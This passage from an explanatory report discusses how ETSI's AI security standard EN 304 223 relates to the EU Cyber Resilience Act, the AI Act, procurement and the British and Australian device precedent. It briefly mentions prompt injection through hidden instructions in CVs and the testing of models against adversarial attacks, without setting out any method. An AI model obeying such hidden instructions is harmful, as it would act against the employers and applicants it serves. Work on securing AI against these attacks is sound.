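Ordinary security is not enough to meet the last condition. If the recruitment company sells a program that employers install on their own computers, good passwords and prompt updates would help with the first two conditions, but the company would still have to show that the program resists hidden instructions in CVs. The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements also still apply separately. If the company offers only a website, it may not be able to use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers online processing mainly where it supports a product's function.

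ETSI did receive this request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) of 3 February 2025 is addressed to all three European standardisation organisations. ETSI is still an addressee in the proposed amendment, *Commission Implementing Decision amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618 on a standardisation request* (2026). The Commission made both this request and the second AI request after ETSI had changed its voting rules, but the second AI request continued work that CEN and CENELEC had already started.

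In August 2026 ETSI submitted 17 draft standards to 41 organisations across Europe (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The comment periods ended between mid-September and mid-November, and ETSI expected the final versions by December. Each draft covers one kind of product, such as browsers, firewalls, routers, antivirus software, smart home appliances or internet-connected toys.

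None of the 17 categories is specific to AI. A virus scanner that uses a trained model counts as antivirus software, just like one that uses a list of known viruses. The drafts are in the online folder of ETSI's general cybersecurity committee, CYBER, and there is no sign that the committee on securing AI was formally involved in them. Its members may have contributed as individuals, since companies often send people to several committees.

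These drafts could still matter for some high-risk AI. The clearest overlap is toys, which are both on ETSI's list and among the products whose AI the AI Act can treat as high-risk. A manufacturer of a talking toy could use ETSI's toy standard to meet the first condition of Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, then add evidence on attacks against the model. The standard would then help the manufacturer comply with the AI Act, even though a different ETSI committee drafted it for a different law.

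CEN and CENELEC also published the first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It belongs to their EN 40000-1 series and sets general security principles for a product from design to the end of support. More than 30 standards are planned in total. Publication alone does not give manufacturers a presumption of conformity.

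| Standard | Drafted by | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | ETSI's committee on securing AI | Baseline security of AI | Published; no presumption of conformity |
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | Quality management under the AI Act | Cited; presumption for Article 17 |
| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Cybersecurity under the AI Act | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 |
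| EN 40000-1 series | CEN and CENELEC | General principles for the Cyber Resilience Act | First standard published in November |
| 17 drafts | ETSI, through CYBER | Products under the Cyber Resilience Act | Final versions expected by December |

### Use without a legal duty

EN 304 223 has one formal effect throughout Europe. National standards organisations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, so by now it should be a national standard in every EU and EFTA country. ETSI's rules require this adoption, so it isn't evidence of how many companies use the standard.

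Public procurement may give companies a reason to use EN 304 223. Under EU procurement law, a public buyer that describes its needs by reference to standards should look first to national standards that adopt European ones, and must accept equivalent solutions. The April 2025 specification did not have this priority because it was not a European Standard. A city that wants a chatbot can now ask for EN 304 223 "or equivalent" in its tender, and a private customer can ask for it in a contract.

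The missing test specification makes such clauses harder to enforce. Two bidders could do very different amounts of testing and both claim to meet the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks. The city would have to write its own tests, hire an auditor or accept the bidders' word.

In Britain, the government is the standard's most active supporter. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that the government would soon align its voluntary code with EN 304 223 and that its technology department wanted more companies to adopt the standard. The code would remain voluntary, and because the standard is partly based on it, the alignment would mostly remove differences that arose at ETSI.

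Australia's signals intelligence agency, its Department of Home Affairs and its national research agency, CSIRO, are all members of ETSI, and the country often adopts or adapts ETSI standards, according to IDM. The best-known example so far concerns connected devices.

### The precedent of connected devices

EN 303 645, ETSI's standard for connected consumer products, shows how a voluntary text can become law. It also began as a British code of practice, and ETSI took it through the same stages.

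| Step | Connected devices | AI |
|---|---|---|
| British code of practice | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European Standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| ETSI test specification | August 2021 | In development in January 2026 |
| British legal requirements in force | April 2024 | None |
| Australian legal requirements in force | March 2026 | None |

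No country has made EN 304 223 compulsory, but it is much too early to conclude from this that the standard has failed. British law took almost four years to follow the European Standard on devices, and Australian law took almost six.

The British government made only a small part of EN 303 645 compulsory. Manufacturers may not use universal default passwords, must publish a way to report security flaws, and must state how long they will supply security updates. These requirements come from three of the standard's 13 groups of security provisions. Australia's requirements cover the same three subjects. An inspector can check compliance in an afternoon with the product, its packaging and the manufacturer's website.

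Some provisions of EN 304 223 would be about as easy to turn into law as the device provisions were. An inspector can check whether a company has published a policy on reporting vulnerabilities or recorded the source of its public training data. But the standard gives no way to test the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, so a government that followed the device precedent would probably leave it out. The resulting law would do little about prompt injection.

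It is also easier to decide who is responsible for a device than for an AI system. A door lock has a manufacturer, and an importer can refuse to sell it if the paperwork is missing. But the furniture shop's chatbot depends on a model provider that can change the model at any time, possibly from another country. A law based on EN 304 223 would have to divide duties between the shop and the provider more clearly than the standard does.

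In January 2025 the Commission cited the EN 18031 series, with restrictions, for the EU's cybersecurity requirements for internet-connected radio equipment. CEN and CENELEC had written that series at the Commission's request. The Commission did not cite ETSI's device standard, EN 303 645. That standard became a basis for law in Britain and Australia, but manufacturers selling in the EU needed EN 18031 for the presumption of conformity. EN 304 223 could end up in the same position as EN 303 645 if prEN 18282 is published and cited.
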